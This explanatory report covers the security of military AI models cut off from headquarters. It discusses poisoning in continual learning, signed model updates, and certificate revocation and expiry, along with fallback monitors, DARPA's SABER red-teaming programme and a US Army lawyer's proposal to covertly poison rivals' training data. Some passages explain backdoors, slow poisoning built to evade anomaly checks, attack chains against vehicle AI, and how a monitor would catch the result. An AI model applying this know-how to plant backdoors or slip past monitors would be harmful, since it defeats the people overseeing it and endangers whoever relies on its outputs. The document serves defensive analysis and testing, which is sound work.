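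With a training method called Learning without Forgetting, final accuracy over all classes fell from 48.8 percent to 39.1 percent after the simple attack and to 39.9 percent after the bait. The bait lowered accuracy on later stages by 7.4 points, compared with 1.1 for the simple attack. When the researchers trained a model on all the stages together, the blurred pictures harmed almost nothing except their own stage's classes. Another continual learning method lost only one or two points, but its accuracy without an attack was just 33.9 percent.

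Both attacks need to alter nearly everything they target. Blurring 80 percent of the pictures in the bait classes did much less harm than blurring all of them. An outsider would struggle to alter that much of a large shared collection, but a lone vehicle may film through the same smoke for an entire stage. A dirty lens might have a similar effect without an enemy. The usual check would miss the problem, because the pictures the vehicle sets aside for testing come from the same stage and would be blurred too.

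Pawlak and colleagues propose saving the weights before each stage and restoring them if the stage appears to be poisoned. Their software measures how much training has changed the activity in each layer of the model, then compares the pattern with that of an early stage known to be clean. It caught 80 percent of the simple attacks and 60 percent of the bait attacks, and wrongly flagged about 2 percent of clean stages. The paper describes a test set in which 8 percent of stages were poisoned, but its percentages fit 45 clean stages and 20 poisoned ones for each attack. All the clean stages were ordinary photographs from one collection, so the test doesn't show whether the software would wrongly flag a harmless change in conditions, such as the first snow of winter.

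The model was better protected when it also trained on 2,000 stored pictures. The poisoned stage still suffered, but the others were almost unaffected. Pawlak and colleagues guaranteed that the stored pictures from earlier stages were clean, a condition they call unrealistic. A crew could come closer to it by loading checked pictures at the base and preventing the vehicle from overwriting them.

### Freezing the model during a mission

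The simplest defence is to stop the model learning until the mission is over. Pawlak and colleagues note that poisoned data has no effect on a model whose weights are fixed. Freezing the weights also removes the need to combine reports or judge late ones.

A frozen model can't adapt. Suppose a frozen detector finds 90 percent of trucks, but only 60 percent after the enemy repaints them. A detector that learns in the field recovers to 85 percent, unless a poisoned update leaves it at 30 percent. The learning detector then finds more trucks on average if the chance of a poisoned update is below about 45 percent, because 85 − (0.45 × 55) is roughly 60. If the enemy hasn't repainted anything, learning adds little, and any risk of poisoning is a reason to avoid it. A commander may prefer the frozen detector even when its average is lower, because testers measured its weaknesses before the mission.

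A reconnaissance drone that flies for an hour loses very little if its detector is frozen. An hour of footage adds little useful training data, and nobody on board can label it. A detector that trains on its own outputs may also reinforce its mistakes. A crewed vehicle that is out of contact for a month loses more from freezing, and its crew can label what they see. They could keep using the frozen detector while a second copy trains, and switch only if the copy does better on images that the base checked before departure.

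Freezing the weights does not remove a backdoor already in them at departure. The vehicle's recordings can also poison the next version if the base trains on them after the mission. Whenever a link opens for a few minutes, the crew still has to decide whether to install any new weights that arrive.

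## Checking data and updates without a connection

Suppose a reconnaissance unit is three days into a mission and out of contact with headquarters. A courier from a neighbouring battalion brings a drive containing a new map package and new weights for the drones' object detector, which supposedly let it recognise the enemy's latest truck paint. The unit can't ask headquarters whether the files are genuine, but it can make five checks with what it loaded before departure.

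| Check | What the unit must carry | What a pass proves | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Headquarters' public key | Someone with headquarters' private key approved the release | A stolen key, or poisoned training data |
| Hashes against a manifest | Nothing more | The files are unaltered and belong together | Anything wrong before signing |
| Version number | The highest number accepted so far | The release is not older than the installed one | A newer release that never arrived |
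| Local test | A few hundred labelled pictures | The detector works on familiar scenes | A backdoor whose trigger is in none of the pictures |
| Comparison with what is installed | The old model and map, and recent footage | The changes are the expected ones | Faults that both versions share |

### Signatures and manifests

To sign a file, headquarters computes the file's hash and combines it with a secret number, the private key. The unit recomputes the hash and uses the matching public key to check that the signature matches it. Without the private key, nobody can in practice produce a signature that passes this check.

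A detector consists of several files, including its weights, settings and a list of class names. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format with one signature over a manifest that lists every file with its hash. This prevents an enemy from mixing genuine files that don't belong together. For example, class 1 might mean "truck" in the old detector and "tank" in the new one. The new weights combined with the old list would label every tank a truck, even though headquarters had signed both files. With a manifest, the check would fail because the old list's hash wouldn't match the one listed for the new detector.

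The format works with an armed force's own keys and needs no outside service. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, recommends repeating the check just before the software loads the model, in case someone has altered the files on the disk. It leaves problems specific to edge devices, such as drones, to future research.

A signature shows who approved a file but doesn't show whether its training data was clean. If a labelling contractor poisoned the pictures before headquarters trained and signed the detector, the backdoored file will pass every signature check. An insider could also alter a model between training and publication, so the Coalition for Secure AI suggests signing it at both points.

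### Provenance records

A signed record can also state which data and process produced a model. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* describes records that store a dataset's hash, so that anyone can detect later changes to the data. NSA, CISA and FBI recommend a signed ledger that people can add to but not rewrite, where the person who makes each change signs it.

The unit can't inspect training pictures that stay at the base, but if it gets a short radio warning that version 12 of a dataset was poisoned, it can check the provenance record to see whether the new detector used that version. For the maps, the record should give the date of the imagery, because even a genuine map may be out of date.

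### Why an old release can be dangerous

Suppose headquarters has withdrawn version 11 of the detector after finding a backdoor, but the enemy has captured a copy whose signature is still valid. The Update Framework, an open specification for securing software updates, prevents the old version from being installed again by putting version numbers in the signed description of each release. If the unit has already accepted version 14, its software rejects version 11. Uptane, a framework for ground vehicles, uses the same types of signed description.

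An enemy who controls the delivery route can also mount a freeze attack, withholding version 16 and continuing to supply version 15. The Update Framework therefore puts expiry dates on the descriptions. If the newest one available has expired, the software stops the update and reports a possible attack. Ordinary jamming triggers the same alarm, so the alarm can't show whether anyone is withholding a release. The specification leaves the response to each system's designers. A unit with a working detector can usually keep using it.

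Someone with stolen keys could also sign a false release numbered 9,999, and the unit's software would then reject the genuine version 16 as outdated. Replacing the keys clears the false number from the software, but the new keys have to reach the unit. Version checks also block a deliberate return to an older model. If version 15 performs badly, headquarters must reissue version 14's weights as version 16 or let the unit keep version 14 as an approved fallback.

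### Two hundred pictures and a few known crossroads

Suppose the unit carries 200 pictures of its own area, with labels that people at the base have checked. The installed detector gets 170 right and the new one gets 180. A score of 180 alone is compatible with a true accuracy of about 85 to 93 percent. Comparing the detectors picture by picture is more informative. If the new one corrects 14 mistakes and makes 4 new ones, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven only about 3 percent of the time. The crew should still look at the four new mistakes. If all four are tanks labelled as trucks, the crew has a reason to refuse the update.

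The crew can also run both versions of the detector on yesterday's footage, without labelling it, and look at where they disagree. If the update was meant to recognise repainted trucks, the two versions should disagree mainly on trucks. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both versions may contain the same backdoor. Staff at the base should scan the weights for backdoors.

Soldiers can check a new map by comparing the positions of a few crossroads and bridges with coordinates they have measured themselves. This would expose a map that someone had shifted by 300 metres, but not a change confined to a valley that nobody in the unit has visited. Comparing the new map with the old one would also reveal changes in the valley. Buildings missing from the new map may have been destroyed, but a road, a river and a railway that have all moved 300 metres east suggest tampering.

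### A stolen key

Suppose an enemy copies headquarters' signing key on day 2. Headquarters notices at once but can't tell the unit until the link returns on day 9. The unit may accept false files for seven days, including any on the courier's drive.

Certificates can shorten this period. A certificate is a signed statement from a certificate authority that a public key belongs to a named signer until a certain date. The unit trusts the authority's key and accepts a signer only with a valid certificate. Then:

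days of exposure = (expiry or reconnection, whichever comes first) − day of theft

If the certificate expires on day 4, the exposure falls to two days. But from day 4 the unit refuses genuine updates signed with that certificate, such as a package that headquarters signed on day 1 and a courier delivers on day 5. The unit can't safely trust the date in the signature, because the thief can write any date. An independent time-stamping service with its own key could confirm when headquarters signed the package.

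The two-day figure also depends on headquarters noticing the theft. If headquarters misses it, the authority may renew the certificate for the stolen key. Certificates are not secret, so the thief can attach the renewed one to false files.

In a report for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, *Optimization of protocol operations in a Public Key Infrastructure*, Fongen (2010) compared ways of dealing with certificates that are no longer valid. He calculated the traffic in a network with 50,000 certificates and 400 active users, each checking 400 signed messages a day.

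| Method | Bytes per second, each user | Bytes per second, central server | Need for a connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each user downloads a list of revoked certificates | 7.15 | 2,860 | Medium |
| The authority sends out the list, usually only the changes | 1.83 | 1.83 | Medium |
| Users check each certificate online | 13 | 5,190 | High |
| Certificates expire after four hours | 0.17 | 69 | Medium |

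Fongen recommended short-lived certificates, with each sender attaching its own to the message so that the receiver doesn't have to fetch it. Everyone in his network signs messages, so everyone needs a connection to renew their certificates. Model updates are easier because only headquarters signs them. If headquarters attaches a fresh certificate to each package, the receiving unit can check the package offline. But a four-hour certificate would expire while a courier was carrying the package, so the certificate has to last longer than the slowest delivery that headquarters wants the unit to accept.

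Revocation lists can be too large to download over a field radio. The US Department of Defense publishes daily lists for 49 certificate authorities, totaling more than 231 megabytes. At 9.6 kilobits per second, a full set would take more than two days to download and be out of date on arrival. The department recommends online checks instead, which a disconnected unit can't make. A unit that accepts models from only one authority needs just that authority's list, which would take about an hour to download if it were of average size.

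Requiring two signatures, with the keys kept in different places, gives better protection because one stolen key is useless on its own. The Update Framework supports this and lets a unit catch up on key changes it has missed. Each new list of trusted keys is signed with both the old and the new keys, so the unit can verify every change in order without trusting the courier. A genuine courier could therefore end the exposure six days early by bringing the new list on day 3, though an enemy's courier would leave it out.

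*Revocation of User Certificates in a Military Ad Hoc Network* argues that communication between users in the field may matter more than reliable authentication. That is reasonable for an urgent radio message, but a model update can usually wait to be authenticated, because the unit can keep using the detector it already has.

### Permissions that shrink with time

In the preprint *Tactical Edge Triad Architecture*, Campbell (2026) proposes a broader design for systems that lose contact. Before a mission, command, legal and safety staff sign a package of rules on what the system may do, where and when. The rules might require 95 percent confidence before the system classifies a target, or limit it to three targeting recommendations an hour. A separate component blocks anything outside these limits, and the AI can't bypass it. Nobody may change the rules while the system is disconnected.

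The system's permissions also shrink the longer it goes without verified contact. For the first 24 hours it may do everything in the package. It then may no longer recommend attacks, and after 48 hours it may only sense passively and report its status. After 72 hours it may only protect itself and send a beacon. Planners can change these times for each mission.

The schedule limits how long a captured or compromised system stays dangerous, but an enemy who jams communications for three days can disable every system that follows the schedule. Our unit's drones would do no useful work from day 3 to day 9. In one of Campbell's scenarios, ground sensors stay in place for 30 days and may lose their links for weeks. Under the default times, a sensor that never made contact would spend 90 percent of its mission sending a beacon. Time since contact is also a poor measure of whether a model is safe,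 because a detector backdoored before departure has full permissions on the first day.

Both the schedule and certificate expiry depend on a trustworthy clock. An enemy who sets the clock back restores lost permissions and makes expired certificates valid again. Satellite time helps only if the receiver can authenticate the signals. Campbell calls for a clock that reveals tampering and a hardware counter that can't run backwards, and warns against relying on the schedule without them. If the clock shows a date before the mission began, the system should stop acting on its own, which means a dead clock battery could ground a drone that otherwise works.

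Campbell tested the design only on paper, using the sensor scenario and another with a swarm of four to eight drones. The timings for cryptography come from published benchmarks, while those for checking the rules and monitoring the AI are estimates. He estimates that these checks together add about 15 milliseconds per decision on a modest processor, give or take 40 percent. The design is meant to detect more than 90 percent of adversarial inputs, but he hasn't measured whether it does.

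### Official advice that assumes a link

The 2025 guidance from the NSA, CISA, the FBI and their allied partners is for organisations that use AI in daily operations, including defence contractors and owners of national security systems. Units can follow much of it offline if they prepare before departure.

| Recommendation | Does it need a live connection? |
|---|---|
| Check hashes and signatures | No, if the unit already has the keys |
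| Use trusted certificate authorities | Yes, to learn promptly that a certificate has been revoked |
| Trace data through a signed ledger | Yes, for entries made after departure |
| Require suppliers to certify their data | No, buyers do this in advance |
| Monitor accuracy continuously | Partly: the unit can record inputs and outputs, but often lacks the right answers |
| Update models regularly with current data | Yes, or a courier |
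| Combine several models | No, but it needs more computing power |

The agencies also recommend "zero trust" systems, which verify users and devices repeatedly instead of trusting everything inside a network. Campbell points out that the standard guidance for such systems assumes at least a degraded link to the servers that confirm identities.

Regular updates can also give attackers a way to poison a system. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues (2025) lists real poisoning attacks on Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and the malware-checking service VirusTotal. Each attack relied on the system continuing to learn from new data after its release.

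NIST's hash check for downloaded training data works offline if the unit has an authentic copy of the hashes. NIST also advises tracing an attack to the poisoned examples, but this requires the training set, so it has to be done at the base. The most useful suggestion for an isolated unit is to treat every model as untrusted and design the rest of the system to limit the harm a model's outputs can do.

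### Falling back to something simpler

Engineers have used this approach in control systems since at least the 1990s. In the Simplex architecture, which Campbell adapts, a complex controller that has not been fully verified normally runs the system while a simpler, verified one stands by. A monitor switches to the simpler controller when the complex one is about to break a safety limit. ASTM F3269, a standard for uncrewed aircraft, also requires monitors that can override unsafe commands.

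Suppose a drone flies at 100 kilometres per hour, needs 150 metres to turn round and must not cross a boundary. If the monitor checks its position once a second, the drone can travel 28 metres between checks, so the monitor has to take over at least 178 metres before the boundary. The monitor needs no information about why the AI chose the course. But a spoofed satellite position would give both the monitor and the AI the wrong location, so the monitor needs a second source of position data, such as the drone's inertial estimate.

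A detector is harder to supervise because no simple, verified program can reliably tell a military truck from a school bus. The monitor can only look for odd behaviour, such as a sudden rise in the number of reported tanks, and restrict what the detector's answers can trigger. For the courier's update, the crew could arrange the fallback in steps:

1. The new detector runs beside the old one, and its results go only to the crew.
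2. If it passes this trial, it takes over reconnaissance, but a person must confirm every target.
3. If the monitor raises an alarm, the drone returns to the old detector.
4. If the crew no longer trusts either detector, the drone follows only objects that a person has marked, or a pilot flies it.

A drone without a link can't use the last step, so its final fallback has to be automatic, such as flying home on inertial navigation.

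Units already plan fallbacks for their communications. *Mitigation Strategies for Communications Network Discontinuity for C2 in Tactical Environments*, a concept paper by US and British defence staff (Chan, Santry and Hawkins), describes PACE plans, which name a primary, alternate, contingency and emergency method of communicating. The paper also recommends delegating authority before a planned disconnection. Soldiers often don't realise that their radios are affected, so software should detect the loss of connection and start the fallback itself.

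### When the link returns

On day 9 the link may last only five minutes. At 256 kilobits per second, that is enough to send 9.6 megabytes, while a 50-megabyte detector would take 26 minutes. Headquarters should therefore send the replacement keys first, which take less than a second, then the current version numbers, and the large files last. Chan and colleagues similarly recommend sending the most crucial data first in case the link fails again.

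The unit then has to find and remove every file signed with the stolen key that it has accepted since day 2, and return to the last release it installed before the theft. It also has to recheck any reports based on those files. The crew can pick out those reports if the log records which detector and map produced each one. Otherwise, they have to treat a week of reconnaissance as unreliable.

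## Attacking AI vehicles to test them: DARPA's SABER programme

Signed updates and fallback plans protect a unit mainly against failures that somebody has foreseen. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative military research, wants to find unforeseen ones by attacking AI vehicles in the field. In March 2025 it announced SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness). In SABER, a blue team supplies and runs the vehicles, and a red team is authorised to attack them to find their weaknesses.

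DARPA's programme web page, *SABER*, describes the operational security risks of battlefield AI as "largely unknown" because researchers have tested most attacks in simulations or controlled physical settings. DARPA's 2025 invitation to bid, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, objects that researchers usually start with a copy of the model and control exactly what it receives. An enemy has to gain access first, then cope with weather, glare and movement. DARPA therefore treats published results as an upper bound on what attacks can do in practice.

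Suppose a printed pattern defeats a vehicle's detector 90 percent of the time in a laboratory. In the field, the attackers have a 40 percent chance of stealing the weights they need to compute the pattern and a 50 percent chance of placing it where the vehicle will pass. Glare and awkward angles cut the pattern's success rate to 60 percent. The whole attack then works 12 percent of the time (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6).

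The bound applies only to each attack on its own. Nathaniel Bastian, the Army officer who manages SABER, says in DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) that nobody has fully explored how an adversary could combine attacks. An enemy who dazzles a vehicle's thermal camera while using a pattern to fool its ordinary camera might do more damage than laboratory tests of either attack alone suggest.

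### Eight places to attack

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) criticises AI red teams for looking mostly for flaws in individual models and overlooking the systems around them. SABER covers the whole pipeline, from the scene a sensor records to the model's answer. A presentation to bidders, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), marks eight points of attack.

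| Point of attack | What the attacker does | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Surroundings, while the vehicle collects data | Arranges scenes that will poison the training data | After retraining |
| Sensors | Manipulates them directly | At once, or after retraining |
| Feed from sensors to storage | Corrupts the recordings | After retraining |
| Database | Breaks in and poisons the stored data | After retraining |
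| Model | Alters it directly | When the vehicle loads the altered model |
| Live feed to the finished model | Degrades it | At once |
| Running model | Probes it for information about its design or training data | In a later attack |
| Surroundings, during the mission | Adds a backdoor trigger or a deceptive pattern | At once |

An attack can pass through several of these points. The red team might break into a vehicle's computer, copy the weights, compute a pattern and print it on glare-resistant material. DARPA calls such a sequence an "AI kill chain". Few people have all the necessary skills. *AI Integrity* (2026), which proposes government red teams for commercial AI developers, therefore recommends separate exercises for breaking into computers and for attacking models. SABER instead puts specialists from several contractors in one team, so it can test whether one specialist's success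 makes another's attack possible.

An attack counts only if it works through the AI. According to the solicitation, the red team may alter the model's weights or sensor input so that a vehicle steers badly, but it may not take over the steering directly. Without this rule, the team could win by cutting a cable and learn nothing about the AI. A real enemy would also cut cables, so SABER measures the weakness that AI adds to a vehicle, not how easy the vehicle is to stop.

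The rule is harder to apply to a vehicle that is cautious by design. The ground vehicle probably comes from RACER, a DARPA programme for off-road driving, because a bidder called it that and DARPA did not object. RACER vehicles can drive without GPS or mapped routes, according to Defence Blog's *DARPA completes RACER autonomous vehicle testing* (2026), so a false satellite position may do little harm. But Inside Unmanned Systems' *DARPA's RACER Program Crosses Finish Line* describes software that becomes more cautious around unusual objects, such as an awkwardly parked vehicle or warning cones. An enemy could slow the vehicle by leaving a few cones on a track. This exploits the AI's perception, but a human driver might slow down too, so somebody would have to decide whether it counts under the rule.

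### What the red team gets and what it must find

In the ground exercise, a vehicle drives itself across rough terrain to a goal, and the red team tries to lower its average speed. In the air exercise, a rotary-wing drone flies reconnaissance or strike missions, and the red team tries to make more of the missions fail. Each exercise lasts nine months, with experiments of about a week in months 1, 3, 6 and 9. DARPA told bidders to budget for four trips to Seattle and four to West Point, New York.

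Contractors develop the attack techniques and combine them into a toolkit, which a government team uses against the vehicles. In month 1 the team has only existing tools, so that later experiments can show how much the new ones help.

The red team receives no passwords or model weights in advance, and nobody installs backdoors for it. It may then attack any part of the pipeline, including a working copy of the process that retrains the model. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the agency will also vary the team's access, from full knowledge of the model to almost none, so some tests will presumably relax the starting rule. The comparison between tests could be one of SABER's most useful results, because it would show how much stolen weights help an attacker, and therefore whether encrypting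 a drone's processor is worth the expense.

### Scoring damage, time and cost

DARPA scores each attack with a measure called AI Red Team Effectiveness:

effectiveness = 1 ÷ (θP × *P* + θT × *T* + θC × *C*)

*P* is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its performance without one, so a lower *P* means more damage. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of preparing and delivering the attack, each scaled to between 0 and 1. The three θ values are weights that add up to 1 and reflect how much each factor matters in the exercise.

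Preparation time matters because the target changes. If a pattern takes a month to compute and the blue team retrains its model every two weeks, the pattern will be out of date before anyone can print it. Cost determines how often an enemy can repeat an attack. An attack that needs a million-dollar transmitter for each vehicle threatens a large fleet less than one that uses a printed sheet anyone can copy.

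Suppose a vehicle averages 20 kilometres per hour when nobody attacks it. The table compares two attacks with no attack, using two possible sets of weights for damage, time and cost.

| Attack | Speed under attack | *P* | *T* | *C* | Score, weights 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | Score, weights 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick and cheap | 10 km/h | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.50 | 2.17 |
| Slow and expensive | 6 km/h | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.74 | 2.44 |
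| None | 20 km/h | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.25 |

Which attack scores highest depends on the weights. With the first set, doing nothing scores higher than an attack that cuts the vehicle's speed by 70 percent, so DARPA would need to give damage a much larger weight or exclude attacks that have no effect. The solicitation does not specify the weights and allows them to differ between the exercises. If they do differ, DARPA could learn little about the drone from the ground vehicle's score.

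DARPA wants effectiveness to rise 10 percent above the baseline by month 3, 20 percent by month 6 and 40 percent by month 9. With the first set of weights, a 40 percent rise would take the quick attack from 2.5 to 3.5. The team could achieve this either by slowing the vehicle to about 5.4 kilometres per hour instead of 10, or by cutting the attack's time and cost by about three-quarters without slowing the vehicle any further. A commander would need to know which had happened, so the three components are more useful than the combined score.

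The score is also an awkward measure of risk. Bastian suggests 1 ÷ effectiveness as a stand-in for operational risk, but this number falls as attacks improve, so a low value means high risk. For the drone, his presentation lists the mission failure rate as the numerator of the ratio *P* and the success rate as the denominator. Taken literally, this would give a more damaging attack a worse score. The solicitation's definition avoids this problem by comparing performance with performance.

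Measuring success by missions is closer to what a commander cares about than measuring a detector's accuracy, but it hides some important differences. A drone that flies home without attacking and one that hits a school bus each count as one failed mission. A ground vehicle driving at full speed towards a minefield may score well until it reaches the mines.

A week of flying may also be too short to give a precise answer. Suppose a drone completes 18 of 20 missions without interference and 12 of 20 under attack. *P* is 0.67, but these results are compatible with any value from about 0.45 to 0.98, so 20 missions could not confirm a 10 percent improvement in the attack.

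Even a clear rise in the score between months 1 and 9 would not prove DARPA's main hypothesis, that the new tools make a red team more effective, because the team also gets to know the vehicle and the terrain during that time. A separate team attacking in month 9 with only the old tools would show how much of the improvement came from practice. The score could also fall even if the red team gets better, because DARPA plans to share findings with the blue team, whose engineers might fix the vehicle's weaknesses between experiments.

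### Three contracts and no published results

SABER started about three months late, judging by its known contracts. DARPA moved the deadline for proposals from 6 May to 3 June 2025 and told bidders to expect a start in early November, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Deadline extended on project to determine vulnerability of military AI systems* (2025). SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) reproduces the official notice of a $3.9 million award to BAE Systems on 1 February 2026. A $4.7 million contract with Lockheed Martin began the same day and runs until 31 January 2028, according to HigherGov's *HR001126CE029* (2026), which records 51 bids.

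In May, Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop attacks that work in the physical world, with Scientific Systems Company as its partner. The three contracts add up to about $12.6 million. There may be others, since DARPA planned several awards for attack techniques and one for the toolkit.

If DARPA's 24-month schedule runs from 1 February 2026, the experiments fall in these months:

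| Experiment | Target for effectiveness | Ground vehicle | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | Baseline | June 2026 | March 2027 |
| Month 3 | 10% above baseline | August 2026 | May 2027 |
| Month 6 | 20% above baseline | November 2026 | August 2027 |
| Month 9 | 40% above baseline | February 2027 | November 2027 |

On this schedule, the red team should have attacked the ground vehicle three times by early December 2026. No public report confirms that any of the experiments took place, and neither DARPA nor the contractors have published results, so nobody outside the programme can say whether patterns, poisoning or false signals stop a complete vehicle more often or less often than laboratory tests suggest.

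The results may stay secret. Participants in the experiments need a security clearance, and DARPA must approve any publication. TrojAI, by contrast, posted its scores on a public leaderboard. SABER has a better reason for secrecy, because its attacks target vehicles that could enter service within one to three years. Sinha, Grimes and Lucassen (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, point out that flaws in AI systems are often impossible to patch, so a published attack could stay useful to an enemy for a long time. DARPA could still publish how much the attacks reduced performance without explaining how they worked.

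### GARD and the allied trials

DARPA had already spent several years on defences. Its programme Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) tried to protect models against broad categories of attack, because existing defences tended to stop only the attack their designers had in mind. DARPA's *GARD* lists the programme's public products, which include Armory (a virtual testbed for comparing defences), the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (software for attacking and defending models) and APRICOT (a set of pictures for testing printed patterns against object detectors).

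GARD also passed tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. The Pentagon requested $10 million for the programme in fiscal 2024, its last planned year, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). About a year later, Bastian told SABER's bidders that no adequate tools existed for red-teaming AI in operational conditions. This is consistent with GARD having delivered tools, because a defence that protects a detector in Armory may not help when an attacker has corrupted the camera or the database. DARPA told bidders that it was interested in finding vulnerabilities and not in defence, so somebody else will have to fix whatever SABER's red team finds.

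Bastian's presentation goes further, claiming that operational AI red-teaming "does not exist". This seems too strong given allied trials. In a late-2023 trial called TORVICE, Australian scientists attacked British and American robotic ground vehicles with electronic warfare, lasers and interference with their positioning. The Australian Department of Defence (2024) quotes Kimberly Sablon, a Pentagon official, as saying the three countries had carried out "rigorous red teaming" of their autonomous and AI systems. The attacks it describes were aimed at sensors, positioning and communications. SABER also attacks the training data and the model, so DARPA's claim is more reasonable if it refers to tests of the whole pipeline. The Australian announcement doesn't say how many missions failed.

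NATO's DiBaX experiments in Latvia in autumn 2025 were mainly about getting equipment to work together, not finding out how an enemy could deceive it. LMT Defence (2025), a company that publicised them, describes two weeks of connecting networks, sensors, AI and uncrewed vehicles from several suppliers and testing how well the combination held up. DiBaX is still relevant to units with broken links because, according to *NATO launches largest digital warfare exercise in Latvia* (2025), it included autonomous vehicles that scout and carry supplies where communications are denied.

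### Language models and slow poisoning

SABER covers small models that classify what sensors record and excludes generative models, including the language models that intelligence analysts use. Bastian says in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that this is because industry already red-teams generative AI but pays little attention to older kinds of machine learning in battlefield systems. This is a sensible way to divide a small budget, but a company that tests its chatbot for harmful answers may not test how it behaves when a military unit carries a copy with a poisoned document collection.

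SABER's scope includes poisoning, but the programme's design favours attacks that work quickly. The solicitation gives the example of an intruder who alters stored training data so that a model performs badly in one environment and well on test ranges. That would be a serious problem for any army that approves vehicles on test ranges. In the experiments, though, the blue team might never retrain on the red team's data. DARPA promised bidders that it would test poisoned data pipelines but did not guarantee that any particular poisoned data would reach a model.

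An enemy could also spend two years getting altered pictures into a public dataset, then wait for a supplier to use it. A nine-month exercise is too short to test this, and the effectiveness score would penalise the attack for being slow, even though a patient enemy might not mind waiting. A red team could shorten the test by starting with a model that is already poisoned, but it would not learn how likely the poison was to reach the model. *AI Integrity* describes a similar difficulty with large commercial models and acknowledges uncertainty about how to red-team the poisoning of pretraining data.

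DARPA plans to experiment with how easily the blue team can detect an attack, but the score has no term for stealth. A hidden backdoor that works for months and an obvious one that engineers remove the next day get the same score if they do equal damage during the test and take the same time and money to prepare.

### Is the lost link part of the test?

The drone exercise includes a loss of communications. In Bastian's presentation, electronic warfare hijacks or removes human control, and the blue team's autonomy is supposed to complete the mission anyway. The red team then attacks this autonomy through its sensors and incoming data. The exercise is therefore close to the situation of a reconnaissance drone that has lost its operator.

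The published plans don't include measuring the loss of the link. DARPA told bidders it had no interest in cyber attacks on the blue team's command posts, although the red team may attack communication pathways within the vehicles if this causes an error in the AI. DARPA also described a human "on the loop", who supervises the system and can intervene, which suggests that at least some tests keep a connection. TORVICE, by contrast, explicitly tested whether vehicles could preserve their network as well as complete their missions.

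SABER could measure the value of a link by running the same attack with and without one. If a drone kept 80 percent of its normal success rate when an operator could intervene, but only 50 percent when alone, the link would be worth 30 percentage points against that attack. Planners could compare that benefit with the cost of a better radio. A further test could leave the drone disconnected for several weeks while the base finds and repairs a poisoned model. This would show how long a unit stays exposed, but it would need much longer than a week in the field.

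The toolkit will be useful for attack as well as testing. When a bidder asked about ways to attack an adversary's AI-enabled drones, DARPA answered that they were "certainly within scope". A method that slows an American vehicle at a test site could also work on an enemy vehicle with similar sensors and a similar model.

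## Poisoning an enemy's data as state policy: the proposal and the objections

DARPA plans to use SABER's attacks on American test vehicles. In June 2025 Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, proposed using data poisoning against the military AI of countries such as China and Russia before any war begins. His article, *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon*, appeared on Articles of War, a blog run by the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy.

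The essay is a personal argument by an officer then studying at the Army's law school, with the usual disclaimer that it may not reflect official policy. It is not evidence that the United States has such a programme. Inside Telecom's *US Military Employs Data Poisoning as New AI Weapon* nevertheless said that the US military "is now deploying" the tactic, and repeated much of Conti's argument without naming him.

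### Conti's plan and its legal route

Conti argues that rivals increasingly rely on AI for reconnaissance and targeting, and that corrupting the training data would weaken these systems before they reach the battlefield, for example by making an enemy drone misidentify American vehicles. He expects rivals to check their datasets and watch for anomalies, so he favours backdoors and small distortions that build up slowly. He thinks the surest method, but also the hardest and riskiest, is to have an engineer on the rival's staff secretly work for the United States. Agents might also get in through laboratories, universities or military contractors.

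Conti proposes conducting the poisoning as covert action under Title 50 of the US Code, which covers war and national defence. Covert action means influencing political, economic or military conditions abroad without openly acknowledging the US role. The president must approve it in a document called a finding, and the government must notify Congress. An intelligence agency would lead the operation, with technical help from the Pentagon. Conti cites as a precedent the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden, which combined intelligence agencies and military forces in this way.

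Conti also cites a Pentagon manual that, by his account, lets defence intelligence units access or exploit foreign military technology, though it defines no specific cyber techniques. Learning how a rival's model works is different from sabotaging it, so most of the legal authority for sabotage would have to come from the presidential finding. Title 50 also forbids covert action intended to influence American politics, public opinion or media, a limit that Conti doesn't discuss. Relabelling tank pictures inside a foreign laboratory is far from that limit, but planting false articles on the open web comes closer to it because American newspapers and chatbots may repeat them.

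Conti claims that poisoning is cheap and deniable and avoids a direct confrontation, while finding and repairing the damage is expensive. It also spreads doubt, and enemy commanders who distrust their targeting software may go back to slower human judgement. If they keep using the software, its errors still help the United States. He writes only that corrupted data "may statistically increase the likelihood" of misidentification.

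Supporters can point to a long history of military deception. The Modern War Institute, also at West Point, likens poisoning to Operation Quicksilver, in which the Allies invented an army under General George Patton to mislead German analysts before the Normandy landings. The method is similar, but Quicksilver targeted a known audience and only had to work for a few months, while a poisoned dataset can stay in use for years among people the deceiver has never heard of.

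### What Chinese military writers propose

Chinese military writers have published similar ideas. In Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025), Peter Singer of the think tank New America and Tye Graham describe a May 2025 article in PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper. The article recommended attacking an enemy's data, algorithms and computing power at the same time. A 2024 study by Chinese military researchers lists data pollution and backdoor insertion as available techniques.

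The practical examples mostly involve ordinary deception. In an exercise in the Gobi Desert, one side set out decoy guns and false unit signatures. The other side, using AI-assisted targeting, fired at them, revealed the positions of its own guns and lost more than half of its firing units. Singer and Graham's article supports Conti's premise that rivals are preparing for this kind of contest, but it gives no example of China poisoning a foreign training set.

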